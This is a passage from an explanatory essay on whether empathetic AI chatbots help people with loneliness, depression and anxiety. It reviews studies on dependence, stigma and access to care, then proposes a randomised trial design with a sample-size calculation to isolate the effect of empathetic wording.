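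The comparison of text and voice suggests that counting empathetic messages is an unreliable way to judge whether a chatbot helps. An automatic classifier found empathy in 47% of the chatbot's messages in text, 43% with the engaging voice and 29% with the neutral voice. Yet people who used text ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent than people who used either voice for the same amount of time. Text and speech differ in many other ways, so the empathy may not have caused this. Comparing the two voices is fairer, and people who used the more empathetic voice were not clearly less lonely than those who used the neutral one.

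People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it longer. Users who thought it recognised and cared about their troubles socialised more with other people, while those who thought it shared their emotions depended on it more. These are also only correlations, but they fit the view that understanding and shared feeling are different and may have different effects.

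### When no other help is available

Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues cite estimates that only 33% of people with depression in rich countries, and 8% in poor ones, receive care from a qualified professional. Cost, distance and long waits keep many people from getting care. In the Americas, the burden of mental and neurological disorders outweighs government spending on them by 3 to 1 in countries such as Canada, and by 435 to 1 in Haiti. For people who would otherwise get no care, a waiting list is the right comparison, and Therabot's result is encouraging whatever caused it. The main reservation is that human staff monitored Therabot, and a chatbot in a country without therapists might not have that supervision.

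Stigma is another barrier, and chatbots may have an advantage here. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Yaoxi Shi, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 1,900 people about sharing a recent emotional experience. Participants expected more emotional support from a human than from an AI, but also much more judgement. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, but the human alternative was a stranger. Someone ashamed of their drinking might tell a chatbot first and, if it responds well, might then tell a doctor.

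Herbener and colleagues suggest using chatbots within stepped care, where patients start with the least intensive treatment and move up if it doesn't work. Stepped care depends on somebody noticing when a treatment hasn't worked. They also point out that many people with symptoms don't think they need care, and a chatbot that users have to seek out won't reach them.

The same qualities could keep people from treatment. A chatbot is always available and never seems impatient, so a person with worsening depression may get just enough relief each evening to put off seeing anyone. Comfort from a chatbot could leave the woman with the biopsy worse off if it replaced a phone call. The American Psychoanalytic Association's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* raises a different concern, that people whom a chatbot fails to help may give up on therapy altogether.

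Yaoxi Shi and colleagues asked people to choose between talking to a human and talking to an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI for a future emotional experience, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. The shift occurred even among people who had originally wanted a human. Using data from the OpenAI and MIT trial, the researchers also found that daily conversations moved people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

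The finding makes it plausible that people would delay seeking care, but it doesn't show that they do. It rests on a stated preference rather than on whether people cancelled appointments, and the human in the short experiments was an untrained stranger, whose support often disappointed people who had asked for a human. In the same experiments, people rated the AI above the human only if they had chosen the AI, though an LLM judge found the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it. So a clinic shouldn't expect patients who wanted a nurse to rate a chatbot as highly as patients who chose it.

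### A trial that could isolate empathy

To find out whether empathy itself helps, researchers need groups that differ in empathetic wording and nothing else. They could recruit adults who are already waiting for treatment for depression or anxiety, let everyone keep their place in the queue, and randomly assign them to six groups:

| Group | Attention | Information | Technique | Empathetic wording |
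|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list only | No | No | No | No |
| Chat about neutral topics | Yes | No | No | No |
| Information, plainly worded | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Information, empathetically worded | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information and CBT, plainly worded | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Information and CBT, empathetically worded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the last four groups answers the main question. The difference between the plain and empathetic versions shows what empathy adds, with and without CBT, and the difference between the versions with and without CBT shows what CBT adds. The neutral chat shows how much of the benefit comes from regular attention, and the waiting list shows whether any of the chats is better than no treatment.

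The system should first choose the facts, advice, questions and exercises for each reply, then word them either plainly or empathetically, at similar length. Reviewers would check that both versions give the same advice, since warmth can reduce accuracy. The plain version should be polite, because a difference between the versions could otherwise be due to harm from coldness rather than benefit from empathy. Everyone would get the same schedule of sessions, and researchers would record attendance as a separate outcome, since empathy might help mainly by bringing people back. Clinicians would have to monitor every chatbot group for signs of danger.

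Such a trial needs many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each side of a comparison needs about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.18, which Howick and colleagues found for human practitioners, would take about 485 people on each side of the comparison. The comparison of wordings uses all four main groups, so they would need about 970 people in total, plus the two other groups and an allowance for dropout. Testing whether empathy helps more when it comes with good technique would take about four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size.

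Researchers should separately measure each step from perceived empathy to improvement in symptoms. Every week, participants would rate how well the chatbot understood them. To measure disclosure, everyone could answer the same sensitive questions in the chat and on a confidential form, and researchers could compare the answers to see what people had held back in the chat. Appointment records would show who took up treatment, and clinicians who didn't know which group each participant was in would assess symptoms after eight weeks and again after six months.

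If the empathetic wording raised perceived empathy by 0.5 standard deviations and improved symptoms by 0.1, each standard deviation of perceived empathy would improve symptoms by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. This holds only if the wording affects symptoms through perceived empathy alone, so the advice and the schedule have to match across groups. Correlating empathy ratings with recovery within the trial would not show whether empathy helped, because people who are getting better rate their helper more kindly.

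Researchers can also use the waiting list to test whether the chatbot's comfort delays care. When the clinic offers each participant an appointment, the researchers record who declines. People who have recovered may reasonably decline. But if people in the empathetic groups declined more often while their symptoms were no better, the chatbot's comfort would have kept them from treatment they still needed.
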